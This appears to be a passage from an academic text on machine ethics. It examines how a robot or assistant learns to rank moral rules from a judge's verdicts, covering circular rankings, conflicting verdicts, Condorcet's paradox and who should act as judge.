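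Dargasz's agent ignores feedback about a duty it already accepts. For example, the judge may report a violation when the agent accepts the duty to rescue someone but its rescue policy takes a different route from the one the judge expects. The agent then doesn't update its reason theory, which is sensible because the update would rank the rescue rule above itself. But this doesn't prevent the contradiction above, where the robot had accepted one duty and the judge demanded the other.

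GRACE separates these cases further. When its overseer reports a violation, the Moral Module checks whether its own list of permissible acts was wrong or the agent departed from a correct list, then sends the feedback to the component at fault. This prevents the ranking from being revised when the agent fails to follow a correct list, but it doesn't settle what to do if two overseers disagree about the ranking.

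### Circular rankings from a consistent judge

Two rules can also come to outrank each other when the judge is consistent. Suppose Baum and colleagues' robot has learned only the rescue rule. Someone is standing on the bridge in front of it, but the robot could still cross a longer, empty bridge to the east in time for a rescue. Moving south and moving east both begin a rescue, so the shield allows both. The robot goes south and pushes the person off the bridge.

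The judge correctly says that the robot should have waited, which here only means staying off the occupied bridge. The robot adds the wait rule and ranks it above the rescue rule, because it had accepted the rescue rule. But the two duties did not conflict, since the robot could have fulfilled both by going east. Later, the robot faces the dilemma with a single bridge. It waits, as its ranking requires, and the judge correctly says that it should have attempted the rescue. The robot now also ranks the rescue rule above the wait rule, so each rule outranks the other and the robot recognises neither duty in the dilemma.

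The update also leaves out comparisons it should make. Suppose three unranked rules support acts A, B and C, and the robot can do only one. It does A, and the judge says it should have done C. The robot ranks the rule for C above the rule for A, but not above the rule for B, which it hadn't accepted. Next time it may do B, and the judge will have to correct it again. Horty's model of precedent would have ranked the reason for C above both others after the first decision.

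A better update would rank the judge's rule above every *triggered* rule whose act is incompatible with the one the judge named, and above no others. In the two-bridge case, the robot would then leave the wait and rescue rules unranked, since it could have followed both. In the three-act case, it would learn both comparisons at once.

This version never produces a circle if the judge follows a fixed ranking of all the rules and agrees with the robot about which acts exclude each other. The robot places another rule below the judge's rule only if the other rule was triggered and its act excluded the one the judge required. If the judge had ranked the other rule higher, it would have defeated the judge's rule, and the judge would have given a different verdict. So the robot learns only comparisons that the judge already accepts.

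Dargasz gives an example in which the robot should rank one rule above several others at once. A person and an animal are drowning in different places, and the animal is closer. The robot has separate rules for rescuing people, animals and living beings in general. If the judge says the robot should have saved the person, the robot ranks the rule about people above the other two. The revised update gives the same ranking, provided that saving the person first conflicts with both of the other duties, as Dargasz thinks it probably would.

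The revision doesn't cover every conflict. The act the judge named may be compatible with each of the robot's other duties separately, but not with all of them together. In that case, the judge also has to say which duty should give way.

### What to do with opposite verdicts

A human judge may not follow a fixed ranking of the robot's rules. The judge might reasonably put rescue first if the swimmer is struggling but want the robot to wait if the swimmer is calm. If the robot's only label is Drowning, it can't tell the two cases apart, and the judge seems to have reversed the ranking. Jahn and colleagues point out that an overseer's observations may differ from the agent's, but they leave this out of their model.

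One simple policy is to follow the most recent statement when two statements about the same act conflict. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, prove that their logic does this. In their example, someone first demands help with the cooking on Monday and later forbids such help in the morning. The later statement applies on Monday morning, while the earlier one still applies on Monday afternoon.

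This is reasonable when one person changes their mind about how others should behave in their kitchen. It works badly for the calm swimmer, because after that verdict the robot would also wait when a swimmer is struggling. It also works badly when two judges disagree, because the robot's duty would then depend on who spoke last. Olson and colleagues list two other common policies, preferring the more specific norm and preferring the norm from the higher authority. Neither helps if the judges have equal authority and cite the same two labels.

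The robot should instead check each verdict against the earlier ones, as Horty's model requires, and ask the judge about any contradiction. If the judge can point to a fact that distinguishes the cases, such as the swimmer being calm, a programmer can add a label for it. If there is no such fact, somebody has to overrule one of the verdicts. Until then, the robot should treat the rules as unranked, because a tie still leaves it with one of the two duties.

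To overrule a verdict properly, the robot has to store the verdicts as well as the ranking they produce. Suppose it has learned that B outranks A and that C outranks B. Dargasz's agent also records that C outranks A, because it adds every comparison that follows from the ones it has. If someone later withdraws the verdict about A and B, deleting only that comparison would leave C above A, which the remaining verdict doesn't support. The robot should therefore rebuild the ranking from the remaining verdicts.

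### Who should judge

Baum and colleagues expect people to find the role of judge easy, because we naturally give reasons when we accuse someone of doing wrong. But the judge has the final say on the agent's norms, and being able to give reasons doesn't entitle someone to decide for others. Jahn and colleagues suggest several candidates for the role, including a user, a human overseer, a committee of experts and a constitution drawn up through public debate.

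Letting a user teach the assistant how to rank its rules is risky if those rules protect that user. In the therapy example, a patient who wants to hurt himself could teach the assistant that it should have followed his wish instead of reporting the danger. The assistant would then rank the rule to follow a patient's wishes above the rule to report danger, and would apply that ranking to other patients if it uses the same reason theory for them.

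Public opinion has problems as well. Dargasz worries that a robot trained on popular approval would rest on ethical relativism without anyone having argued for it. Jahn and colleagues cite the Delphi experiment, in which a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments predicted such judgments accurately but showed systematic biases. Dargasz suggests including ethicists among the judges and starting the agent with reasons that many ethical theories support.

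A committee can produce a circular ranking even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose three experts rank the therapy assistant's rules, from strongest to weakest, as follows:

- **Expert 1:** reporting, wish, privacy
- **Expert 2:** wish, privacy, reporting
- **Expert 3:** privacy, reporting, wish

The committee's three members vote on each conflict as it comes up. Two put reporting above the patient's wish, two put the wish above privacy, and two put privacy above reporting. This is Condorcet's paradox. If the assistant learned as Dargasz's agent does, it would add every comparison that follows from these three. Each rule would then outrank both of the others, and in a conflict between any two of them the assistant would recognise neither duty. The committee should therefore agree on a whole ranking, or at least check each vote against its earlier ones.

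If the robot treats verdicts as binding precedents, the order of cases matters too. The first judge to face the bridge dilemma settles it for later judges, unless they can distinguish their cases. Horty defends precedent as one sensible way for a community to combine its members' values, but he doesn't claim it is the only way or the best.

### Whether the judge replaces an ethical theory

Dargasz says an advantage of her approach is that designers don't have to choose an ethical theory. People can recognise that a drowning person gives them a reason to help, and act on that reason, without knowing which theory is true. A machine might do the same. Jahn and colleagues make a similar claim for GRACE.

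This is convincing for the rules but less so for their ranking. Ross and a utilitarian could both accept the wait rule and the rescue rule, but Ross might have ranked the wait rule higher, while a utilitarian would compare the results. They may therefore disagree about the dilemma, and the judge has to side with one of them. The judge can do this without a theory and leave other cases open, but the method hasn't avoided the disputed choice.

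In the existing experiments, the judge was a program. Dargasz gave it a reason theory that ranked rescue above waiting, and her agent learned the same ranking. This tests whether the agent can learn, but a programmer still chose the norms in advance, as with the normative supervisor. Dargasz acknowledges that this is in tension with her aim of building agents without access to moral truth, and she wants people to replace the program as judge.

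Even then, the judge could not teach the robot everything that matters morally, because the designer chooses the labels and the judge can cite only facts that have one. For example, if the robot's only label for swimmers is Drowning, a judge who thinks that five swimmers matter more than one cannot teach it this.
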